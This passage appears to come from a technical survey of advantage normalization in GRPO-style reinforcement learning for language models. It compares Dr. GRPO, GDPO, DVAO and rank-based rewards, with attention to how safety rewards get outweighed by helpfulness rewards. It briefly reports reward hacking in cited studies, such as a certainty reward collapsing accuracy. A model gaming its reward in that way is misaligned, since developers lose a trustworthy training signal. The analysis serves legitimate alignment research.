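The same simulation gives some evidence that the extra weight helps with hard prompts. It represented each of 6,000 prompts by one adjustable number and trained these numbers for 150 steps. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But GRPO divides by a standard deviation that can't exceed 0.5, which at least doubles every update, so larger steps may explain part of the gap. The simulated prompts also shared no parameters, so the simulation couldn't show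 whether one category would crowd out another, as can happen in a shared network.

Experiments on real models don't settle whether dropping the division by the standard deviation helps. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and found that Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers while maintaining performance. But Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length, and that is the more likely cause of the shorter answers, because dividing by length reduces the penalty per token on long wrong answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) removed only the standard deviation, on a 4-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on four mathematics competitions was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. The division did make a difference in another of the paper's experiments, and the paper attributes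 the contrast to the mathematics rewards being binary and free of noise.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to state how sure they are, reports a small gain from removing the division. The paper's main measure improved by 0.06 on average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and all its later experiments omitted the division.

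### The mismatch returns

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages stay in the units of the reward source. The advantages go back to ±4 for the cover-letter responses and ±0.5 for the nerve-agent responses, and the effective weight of a category again depends on how much its rewards vary within a prompt.

| Scores in the group | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
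|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: −3, 0, 3, 6 | −1.34 to +1.34 | −4.5 to +4.5 |
| Helpfulness: 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | −1.34 to +1.34 | −0.015 to +0.015 |
| Safety: seven 1s and one 0 | −2.65 and +0.38 | −0.875 and +0.125 |
| Safety: eight 1s | 0 | 0 |

Removing the division corrects the second row, where the differences are trivial, but it also makes the advantage for the real safety failure much smaller than the gap between a good and a bad helpfulness response. Lv and colleagues describe the same dilemma. They consider Dr. GRPO reasonable for a single task, but point out that it lets tasks with more variable rewards dominate a mixture. In their measurements, average advantages did vary more across tasks without the division. Dividing by one standard deviation per category avoids both problems, but requires category labels.

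Several prominent systems have nevertheless dropped the division, including *Olmo 3* and, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2. *GDPO* also tested the change on a model learning to call software tools, where the total reward was the sum of one reward for correct calls (from −3 to 3) and another for correct formatting (0 or 1). Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls as well as it did with GRPO, but the formatting reward failed to converge.

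The risk depends on the mixture of sources. If a run uses only verifiers that return 0 or 1, categories with similar pass rates have similar weights. If the advantage formula stays the same, adding a reward model with unbounded scores to such a run could give that model most of the influence over training.

### Equal advantages do not give equal gradients

Even if two categories have no ties and identical advantages, their gradients can differ greatly in size, because GRPO doesn't normalize the log-probability gradient that each advantage multiplies. Wu and colleagues at Meta measured this difference in gradient size in October 2025.

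The training experiments used three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. One set of runs combined programming problems, a number puzzle called Countdown, mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and FinQA's financial questions about text and tables. The other combined three mathematics datasets: DeepScaleR, MATH and simple arithmetic. Each batch had 128 prompts, drawn from the tasks with equal probability, and 16 responses per prompt. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. All tasks therefore had the same reward scale even before GRPO normalized the scores.

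Measuring the gradients took some care. The squared length of a noisy gradient is too large on average, because the noise adds to it. The researchers split each batch in half, computed a gradient $\hat g_1$ from one half and $\hat g_2$ from the other, and used the product

$$\langle \hat g_1, \hat g_2 \rangle$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average and leave the squared length of the true gradient. To save compute, the researchers measured only the model's last attention block, after checking on one model that the first and middle blocks gave the same pattern.

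With the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as for MATH, which makes the gradient itself up to 3.9 times as large. In the mathematics runs, the squared gradients for arithmetic were up to 33 times as large as those for the other datasets, which makes the gradients up to 5.7 times as large. Larger absolute advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but the same advantage corresponded to very different gradients on different tasks. Prompt length, response length and average reward didn't explain the gaps either.

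A large gradient might be justified if the model had more to learn from that task. Wu and colleagues measured learning at a given point as the average reward over the steps after it minus the average over the steps before it. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture but one of the smallest gains, and arithmetic had the smallest gains of the three datasets after the halfway point. In a second test, they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, while giving each task at least a 10% chance. If gradient size were a good guide to learning, average accuracy should have risen.

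| Model | Four tasks, equal sampling | Four tasks, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama 3B | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen 7B | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

It fell in five of the six comparisons. The larger Qwen model gained 1.5 points on programming but lost 6 on Countdown, two of the four tasks.

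These differences are not much larger than the apparent noise between runs. When the researchers repeated the test with a setting that they say made the sampling nearly identical to equal sampling, the Llama model's average was 43.69, still 2.9 points below its score with equal sampling. The table therefore doesn't show that sampling by gradient is harmful, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it always is. The gradient measurements, which are the stronger result, show that equal reward scales and GRPO normalization together don't give tasks equal influence, but the study doesn't show that equal influence would produce a better model.

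This undercuts a claim in *OpenVLThinkerV2* (2026), which describes a model for visual tasks. Its training method reshapes each task's advantages to follow the same bell curve, which the paper says theoretically ensures "inter-task gradient equity". Identical advantage distributions would ensure that only if the log-probability gradients were equally large on every task and equally well aligned with the scores.

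### Corrections to the gradients

Wu and colleagues call for methods that act on the gradients themselves. The most direct one computes a separate gradient $g_k$ for each category, divides it by its length and applies whatever weight $\lambda_k$ the developer chooses:

$$g = \sum_k \lambda_k\, \frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|}$$

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a related rule to train a model to imitate several teachers, rather than for reinforcement learning. It computes the gradients of its main and auxiliary losses separately and rescales them so that their lengths have a fixed ratio. This requires a separate backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) for each loss.

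Giving every category's gradient the same length can also amplify noise, much as GRPO amplifies small differences in scores. When a model has almost mastered the safety prompts, the measured gradient for that category may be mostly sampling error, but the formula would still scale it to the same length as the others. Methods that balance gradients by adjusting the weight of each task's loss can instead give a task too little weight. In *Graph is a Substrate Across Data Modalities* (2026), one such method, GradNorm, improved two of four graph-learning tasks but lowered the score on another by 2.93 points, because it gave that task almost no weight once its loss had fallen faster than the others.

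Some corrections with similar names solve other problems. *Nautile-370M* (2026), which describes a small reasoning model, uses "gradient-balanced GRPO" within a single mathematics task rather than to balance several tasks. The method computes separate gradients for responses with positive and negative advantages, then rescales the second to the length of the first. Ordinary GRPO had made this model worse, while the balanced version improved its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the previous training stage.

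Gradient surgery deals with direction instead of length. If the gradients of two categories point in partly opposite directions, so that $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, it removes the conflicting part of the first:

$$g_1 \leftarrow g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2$$

and treats the second in the same way. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) applies this separately to each module of the network, because it found that some modules had severe conflicts between domains and others had hardly any. Surgery could keep helpfulness training from directly undoing safety training in a given step. But if the two gradients are perpendicular and one is eight times as long as the other, it changes nothing.

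## Normalizing each reward before adding them

Group normalization cancels a source's scale only when that source alone scores the responses to a prompt. Many pipelines add several rewards for each response, as DeepSeek did with its scores for correctness, formatting and language consistency. Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't change the rewards' relative scales, so some developers normalize each reward separately before adding them.

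### What a shared standard deviation leaves in place

Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of reward $k$ within a group, and let $z_{k,i}$ be its score for response $i$ after normalization with its own mean and standard deviation. If $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted total, GRPO's advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}\; z_{k,i}$$

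All the rewards share the divisor $\sigma_{\text{sum}}$, so each reward's influence is proportional to $w_k \sigma_k$ rather than to the developer's chosen weight $w_k$.

Suppose a helpfulness model and a pass/fail safety judge both score four responses to a risky request, with equal weights.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total | Advantage, total normalized | Advantage, each reward normalized |
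|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed but unsafe | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1.17 | −0.39 |
| Safe and useful | 3 | 1 | 4 | +0.65 | +1.02 |
| Safe but vague | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.39 | +0.13 |
| Bare refusal | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.43 | −0.76 |

The helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2.24 and the safety scores have one of 0.43, so helpfulness has 5.2 times the influence on the normalized total. As a result, training reinforces the unsafe response most. Normalizing each reward separately gives the safe and useful response the highest advantage and the unsafe one a negative advantage.

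Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) point out in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that a shared divisor can also be too small. When one reward rises as the other falls, their total varies little, and dividing by its standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain. For example, two responses might score 0.90 and 0.10 for helpfulness, and 0.10 and 0.92 for safety. The totals are 1.00 and 1.02, and GRPO turns this difference of 0.02 into advantages of −1 and +1. If the rewards are normalized separately and weighted equally, they cancel exactly, and both responses get an advantage of 0.

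### How GDPO works

*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes GRPO runs that improved one objective at the expense of the others, and corrects this by reweighting each reward according to its variance. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced the better-known version of the idea, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), in *GDPO*. The method has three steps.

1. Normalize each reward within the group of responses to a prompt, as GRPO does with a single reward. This gives the scores $z_{k,i}$.

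2. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k\, z_{k,i}$$

3. Normalize these sums over all the responses in the batch, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant:

$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}$$

Liu and colleagues motivate the method with a problem they call reward collapse. For example, with two pass/fail rewards and two responses, each response has a total reward of 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages before GDPO's batch step. Values that were 1 in earlier examples are 0.71 here because the paper's standard deviation divides by $G-1$.

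| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a group of two responses, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it beats the other on both rewards or on only one. GDPO gives it twice as much for beating the other on both. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation does the same, but Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages in larger groups and find that GDPO produces many more than either version of GRPO.

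More distinct values don't necessarily make a better training signal, and one of the paper's examples is wrong. In it, three responses have equal totals because one reward gives 1, 1, 0 and the other gives 0, 0, 1. Liu and colleagues say GDPO would yield nonzero advantages here. The two rewards' normalized scores are nonzero but exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero. The same happens whenever two rewards add up to the same total for every response. Separating tied totals requires unequal weights or more than two rewards.

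In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores. They prove that under GRPO a response's advantage depends on its rewards only through their total, so responses with quite different trade-offs can receive the same advantage. GDPO also combines the rewards into a single number. Within one group, it ranks responses exactly as a raw total with weights of $w_k/\sigma_k$ would, so it changes how much of one reward is needed to offset a loss in another, but still allows the offset.

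That exchange rate depends on the other responses in the group. In the risky-request example, one point of safety offsets 5.2 points of helpfulness. If the safe and useful response had been unsafe too, the safety scores would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and one point of safety would offset only 4.5 points of helpfulness. The detailed unsafe response would then get +0.34 and the bare refusal −0.34. So giving the safety judge equal influence doesn't guarantee that unsafe responses score lower than safe ones.

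### What the batch step does to a mixture of categories

Each group's normalized scores sum to zero, so if the program averages over responses, the batch mean is already zero and only the division has an effect. Liu and colleagues included it to stop the advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

The division doesn't equalize categories that have different numbers of rewards. Suppose half the prompts in a batch go to one safety judge, while the other half get four uncorrelated rewards, such as helpfulness, formatting, language and length. With a weight of 1 on every reward and no tied groups, the combined scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the safety prompts and $\sqrt{4} = 2$ on the others. The batch step divides both by 1.58, leaving 0.63 and 1.26, so the safety prompts have a third of the weight instead of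 half. If the four rewards were perfectly correlated, the safety prompts would have a fifth.

The imbalance reverses if the developer makes the weights in each category add up to 1. The four-reward prompts then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and safety gets two thirds of the weight. Neither result is likely to be intentional. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a divisor that accounts for correlations between rewards, but shows that using it in GDPO's batch step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, which can't change the balance between categories. The developer can correct the imbalance by dividing each category's combined scores by that category's own standard deviation.

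### Tool calling and mathematics

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on their tool-calling task, which adds a format reward of 0 or 1 to a correctness reward between −3 and 3. They trained small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt. The table gives results on a public tool-calling benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
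|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The gains over GRPO are modest but consistent across the two models. The 0% is harder to explain. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward in both GRPO runs, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change their ratio within a group, yet the model learned the format only with the division. This may be because the division matters most when all four responses have the same correctness score. Only the format reward then varies, and GRPO rescales its differences to a standard deviation of 1. Without the division, those differences stay small next to the correctness advantages on other prompts.

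In the mathematics experiments, the two rewards had the same range, with one giving 1 for a correct answer and the other giving 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
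|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO shortened responses more than GRPO did and lost less accuracy. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO beat GRPO on all five benchmarks, and GRPO's accuracy reward began to fall after about 400 steps. With each of the larger models, GRPO was more accurate on two of the four benchmarks other than AIME, by less than a point.

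The two rewards had the same range but different spreads, because the models learned to keep within the length limit in about 100 steps. Suppose that half of a group's 16 answers are correct and 15 of the 16 are short enough. The standard deviation is then 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length. In a raw total, exceeding the limit lowers the total as much as a wrong answer does. Under GDPO it lowers the total about twice as much, which may be why GDPO produced fewer overlong responses.

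A test on programming problems used three rewards: the share of test cases passed, a length reward, and a reward for code that ran without errors. GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests on four benchmarks, but GDPO's bug rate was 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points lower and its rate of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower.

### Making an easy reward conditional on a hard one

Normalizing each reward separately should make the weights reflect each reward's intended importance, but in the mathematics experiments changing the weights had surprisingly little effect. Using the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed the share of overlong AIME responses. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share changed by at most 0.4 points with GRPO and 1.3 points with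 GDPO, and lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 did not always increase it.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can solve harder problems, so it learns to earn the length reward first at almost any weight. To fix this, they gave the length reward only to correct answers. Four responses, one for each combination of correct or incorrect and short or long, show the effect with equal weights and before the batch step.

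| Response | Sum with ordinary length reward | Sum with conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +2 | +2.73 |
| Correct but long | 0 | +0.42 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | −1.58 |
| Wrong and long | −2 | −1.58 |

The ordinary reward gives a short wrong answer the same score as a long correct one, while under the conditional reward, being short can't make up for being wrong.

Under GDPO, the conditional reward raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO gained less from the same change. Its AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, with 29.2% of responses over the limit. Its average over the five benchmarks stayed at 68.3%, while GDPO's rose from 68.9% to 70.3%. The weights also became more useful, since lowering the weight on the conditional reward from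 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

Ye and colleagues use a similar condition when training models to write image captions. A caption earns its reward for good language only if its length, relative to a reference caption, falls within a set range. The range has both an upper and a lower limit because a model can raise its completeness score by writing too much and its accuracy score by writing too little.

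### Measuring each reward's gradient

*Two is better than one* reports the most direct test of how the order of normalization affects the gradients. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without answer keys. They combined the voting reward, which favours answers that many sampled responses agree on, with the reward for certainty, and compared two runs that differed only in whether they normalized the rewards before or after adding them.

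To measure each reward's influence, they split the training loss into one part per reward and computed the gradient of each part with respect to the token log-probabilities. The remaining calculation, from log-probabilities to the network's parameters, is the same for both rewards, so the ratio of their influence should carry over roughly to the parameters. It may not carry over exactly, because the network may amplify some directions more than others.

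When the rewards were added before normalization, the certainty gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the voting gradient throughout training. When each reward was normalized separately, the voting gradient was slightly larger. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, peaked at 73.0% with separate normalization and 69.4% without it. By step 280, it had fallen to 67.2% with separate normalization and 46.5% without it.

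This is good evidence that the wider reward dominates the update. The damage depends on which reward dominates. Training on certainty alone drove GSM8K accuracy to zero by step 200, so a run that mostly follows certainty should also deteriorate. A more reliable reward might have done less harm. Each figure also comes from a single run. Separate normalization did not prevent reward hacking on its own. Both runs in the comparison also penalized the tokens that contribute most to a loss of variety, and without that penalty, accuracy under separate normalization fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

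### Rewards that hardly vary

GDPO rescales every reward to the same spread in every group where it varies at all. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward might range from 0.97 to 0.99 over a group of responses that are all in the right language. These differences are negligible when added to a correctness score of 0 or 1, but after separate normalization they count as much as the differences in correctness. *RAGEN-2* proves that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards sets a lower bound on the noise in that prompt's gradient, and that this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Under GDPO, this applies to each reward separately.

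Chen and colleagues rely on the small constant in the divisor to stabilize a reward that barely varies. That works when all the scores are identical, but if 15 of 16 responses pass a check, the failing response still gets a normalized score of −3.9 for that reward, whether the failure is real or a checker error.

Making the reward smaller before normalization doesn't help, because the division cancels any coefficient. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows this in agents trained with ordinary GRPO on a main reward plus a small reward for good predictions. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, most of the variation came from the prediction reward, and normalization scaled it up into advantages of 7 to 9. Changing its coefficient over a tenfold range did not consistently change the size of these advantages, and training collapsed in all three runs. GRPO on a total cancels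 the coefficient only where the main reward is tied or nearly tied, but GDPO does so on every prompt. A developer who wants a reward to count for less has to lower its weight after normalization.

### Rewards that overlap

Equal weights also mislead when rewards measure similar things. Suppose a developer combines a helpfulness score, an overall-quality score and a safety score, each with a normalized standard deviation of 1. If the first two have a correlation of 0.9 and neither correlates with safety, their sum has a standard deviation of

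$$\sqrt{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9} = 1.95$$

so general quality pulls almost twice as hard as safety. Negatively correlated rewards partly cancel instead.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to correct this by multiplying the normalized rewards by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, before adding them. The resulting components are uncorrelated and as close as possible to the original rewards. In the example, this reduces the pull of the two quality scores from 1.95 to 1.41, the value for two uncorrelated rewards. The method still counts the scores as two rewards, so a developer who regards them as one must also lower their weights.

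An improvement in training reward did not carry over to accuracy on held-out problems, and with two rewards the method did worse than GDPO even in training reward. When two rewards have equal weights and equal variances, no gain should be expected, because whitening only divides their sum by $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, where $\rho$ is their correlation, and this leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged.

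In a mixed batch, a response rarely receives every reward in use, so *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates correlations only between rewards that occur together in a task. It updates these estimates with running averages as the model changes.

### DVAO and the return of raw scale

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, object that GDPO's fixed weights ignore how informative each reward is on a given prompt. Their method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization, gives more weight to rewards that vary more within the group:

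$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}\, z_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sum_l w_l \sigma_l}$$

The right-hand side follows because $\sigma_k z_{k,i}$ is the raw score minus its mean. The numerator is therefore the same as for GRPO on the raw total, and the rewards keep their raw proportions. That may be harmless if every reward lies between 0 and 1, as the paper assumes. But if a helpfulness model's scores have eight times the spread of a safety judge's, DVAO restores the 8-to-1 ratio that separate normalization removes.

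DVAO differs from GRPO applied to the total reward only in how much weight it gives each prompt. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, while DVAO divides by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations, which is at least as large. For two rewards with equal weights and spreads, DVAO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the rewards. The advantages are unchanged when the rewards are perfectly correlated, half as large at a correlation of −0.5, and zero when the rewards are exact opposites.

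Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics with a length limit and on tool calling with a format reward. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Tools, 3B | Tools, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 47.8 |
| Add, then normalize | 39.0 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Normalize, then add, no batch step | 38.8 | 45.4 | 53.5 | 44.3 |
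| GDPO | 13.4 | 14.7 | 52.7 | 60.1 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 63.0 |

DVAO had the highest accuracy of these methods in every column. It keeps the same proportions between rewards as adding and then normalizing, so its lead over that method must come from the size of the updates or from giving less weight to prompts on which the rewards conflict.

The table also shows GDPO's worst published failure, on mathematics, where it left both models far less accurate than before training, although at least 97.8% of their responses met the length limit. Jiang and colleagues argue that without adaptive weights, an easy objective such as length can overwhelm accuracy. But GDPO without the batch step used the same two rewards and the same equal weights, and it did about as well as the method that adds the rewards first. The batch step is the only stated difference between the two GDPO versions, yet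 on tool calling with the 7B model it was associated with a 16-point gain. Each figure comes from a single checkpoint, so unstable runs or a fault in one implementation could explain such swings. Still, the results conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that the batch step makes training more stable.

### Results elsewhere

Other groups have had better results with GDPO. Chen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about images by first listing the relevant objects and relations, and found that models trained with GDPO were on average 2% more accurate than those trained with GRPO. Ye and colleagues also report an improvement over GRPO with their captioning rewards. These are continuous scores from a language-model judge, so they resemble the rewards used for helpfulness more than pass/fail checks do.

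*What Broke & Why* records four failed attempts to use GDPO. Plain GDPO with five rewards failed because, according to the guide, the correctness signal became diluted. Of three modified versions, one was unstable, one ran out of memory at about step 213 without having learned anything, and one showed no learning by about step 250. None matched the guide's existing method, which combined the rewards into one score and counted the minor ones only when the answer was correct. These are brief notes on training runs rather than controlled experiments, but the advice to make minor rewards conditional agrees with Liu and colleagues' mathematics results.

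Dilution is a particular concern for safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents with groups of ten responses, lists as a limitation that GDPO treats safety as one of five normalized rewards. If one response in a group of ten fails a pass/fail safety check, it gets −3 from that check. If it also scores one standard deviation above average on each of the other four rewards, its total at equal weights is +1, so training reinforces it. Making the other four rewards conditional on passing the safety check would prevent this.

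## Replacing scores with ranks or quantiles

Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation removes a source's offset and scale, but it keeps the shape of the distribution, so one extreme score can still dominate a group. A developer can avoid this by keeping only the order of the scores.

### Ranks, quantiles and win rates

The cheapest version ranks the $G$ responses to a prompt. Let $R_i$ be the rank of response $i$, from 1 for the lowest score to $G$ for the highest. If there are no ties, the normalized advantage is

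$$A_i = \frac{R_i - (G+1)/2}{\sqrt{(G^2-1)/12}}$$

because the numbers from 1 to $G$ always have that mean and standard deviation. Ranking needs no responses or scores beyond those that GRPO already uses.

A quantile compares a response with the starting model's own responses to the same prompt:

$$Q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y') \le r(x,y) \,\big]$$

A response with a quantile of 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the starting model would write. To estimate this, the developer samples $K$ responses per prompt from the starting model and scores them once, before training. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, used between 1 and 20. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, used 100, and they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimates for a prompt are all within

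$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

of the true values. At 95% confidence the bound is 0.14 for 100 responses and 0.30 for 20. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take 738 responses per prompt.

A win rate comes from a judge that compares responses two at a time. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, reward each response with the share of the others in its group that it beats:

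$$W_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight and 120 for a group of 16. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses fewer by drawing one response at random from the group and comparing the others only with that one. A response gets +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. This takes seven comparisons for a group of eight, but the rewards depend heavily on which response is drawn. If it is the best one, all the others get −1.

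If the judge compares scores from one source, the win rate equals $(R_i - 1)/(G - 1)$ and contains the same information as the rank. Collecting comparisons makes sense only if the judge is better at comparing two responses than at grading one. Comparisons can also be biased by response order. When Jia and colleagues collected them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gave the first response the higher score about 60% of the time. Checking both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

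### Any increasing transformation cancels

Ranks, quantiles and score-based win rates depend only on which of two scores is higher. For any strictly increasing function $m$,

$$m\big(r(x,y)\big) > m\big(r(x,y')\big) \iff r(x,y) > r(x,y')$$

so applying $m$ to all of a source's scores changes nothing. Group normalization has this property only for functions of the form $ar + b$, with $a$ positive. The logit that Meta applied to Llama 2's reward scores, for example, changes their normalized values but not their ranks.

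The function can also differ from prompt to prompt. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model and plotted the scores against their ranks. The relationship varied, so no single transformation of that model's scores would have put all ten prompts on the same scale.

The responses being ranked must still get their scores from the same source. When several rewards apply to each response, the developer has to rank the responses separately under each reward and then add the ranks. If the developer added the raw scores first and ranked the totals, the reward with the widest spread would still mostly determine the order.

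### What the order leaves out

The table compares the two methods on three groups of four responses.

| Scores | Group normalization | Rank advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 9.0 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, 1.73 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| −9.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.73, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

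In the first group, the response that scored 9.0 accounts for 75% of the total squared advantage after normalization and 45% after ranking. If the reward model overrated that response, ranking reduces the error's effect on training. Ranking also lets the model learn from the order of the other three responses, which normalization almost erases.

Ranking discards the size of the differences between scores, which can matter in the third group. Suppose the response that scored −9.0 contains instructions for a weapon and the other three are fine. Normalization discourages only the dangerous response, while ranking also discourages the acceptable one that scored 0.1 and places the two no further apart than the responses that scored 0.2 and 0.3. Like normalization, ranking gives full-sized advantages to trivial differences such as those in the second group.

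Quantiles handle trivial differences better than ranks do. If the starting model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, four responses scoring within 0.03 of one another have quantiles within about 0.006 of one another. The advantages stay small as long as the developer doesn't then divide by the group's standard deviation. However, quantiles still barely distinguish a catastrophic response from any other response at the bottom of the range.

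Ranks and quantiles both correct the balance between categories if there are no ties. Every group of a given size gets the same set of rank advantages, so a category's effective weight equals its share of the prompts. The starting model's quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29 for every reward source.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that replacing scores with quantiles also makes the ideal model's KL divergence from the starting model independent of the reward model, provided that no two responses have the same score. At $\beta = 0.1$, their formula gives a divergence of 1.30 for every prompt. When raw scores followed a bell curve, by contrast, an eightfold difference in spread led to a 64-fold difference in divergence.

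### Ties

Verifiers and judges with short scales often produce ties. In a group of eight with one unsafe response, the seven safe ones share ranks 2 to 8, and the usual rule gives each of them the average, 5. After normalization, the unsafe response has an advantage of −2.65 and the safe ones +0.38. Ordinary GRPO gives the same values, so ranking with averaged ties has no benefit for pass/fail scores.

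Breaking ties at random is worse. Eight equally safe responses would get advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. These errors cancel over many groups, but at a pass rate of 93%, all eight responses tie in more than half of the groups, so much of the safety update would be noise.

A second reward source can break ties more usefully. For example, the four responses to a risky request from the discussion of summed rewards can be sorted by safety first, and by helpfulness only when they are equally safe. The unsafe response then comes last (−1.34), followed by the bare refusal (−0.45), the vague answer (+0.45) and the safe and useful one (+1.34). An unsafe response can't rank above a safe one, however helpful it is, and the developer doesn't have to decide how many points of helpfulness equal a point of safety. However, the bare refusal ranks only one place above the unsafe response.

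With quantiles, the result depends on how ties with the starting model's responses are counted. Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win, while Balashankar and colleagues count it as half. The table shows the results of both rules, and of a third that counts ties as losses, for a safety judge that passes 93% of the starting model's responses. The last column assumes that there are as many helpfulness prompts as safety prompts, that the helpfulness scores have no ties, and that advantages are computed by subtracting only the mean.

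| A tie counts as | Safe response | Unsafe response | Spread | Effective weight of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full win | 1 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 45% |
| Half a win | 0.535 | 0.035 | 0.13 | 31% |
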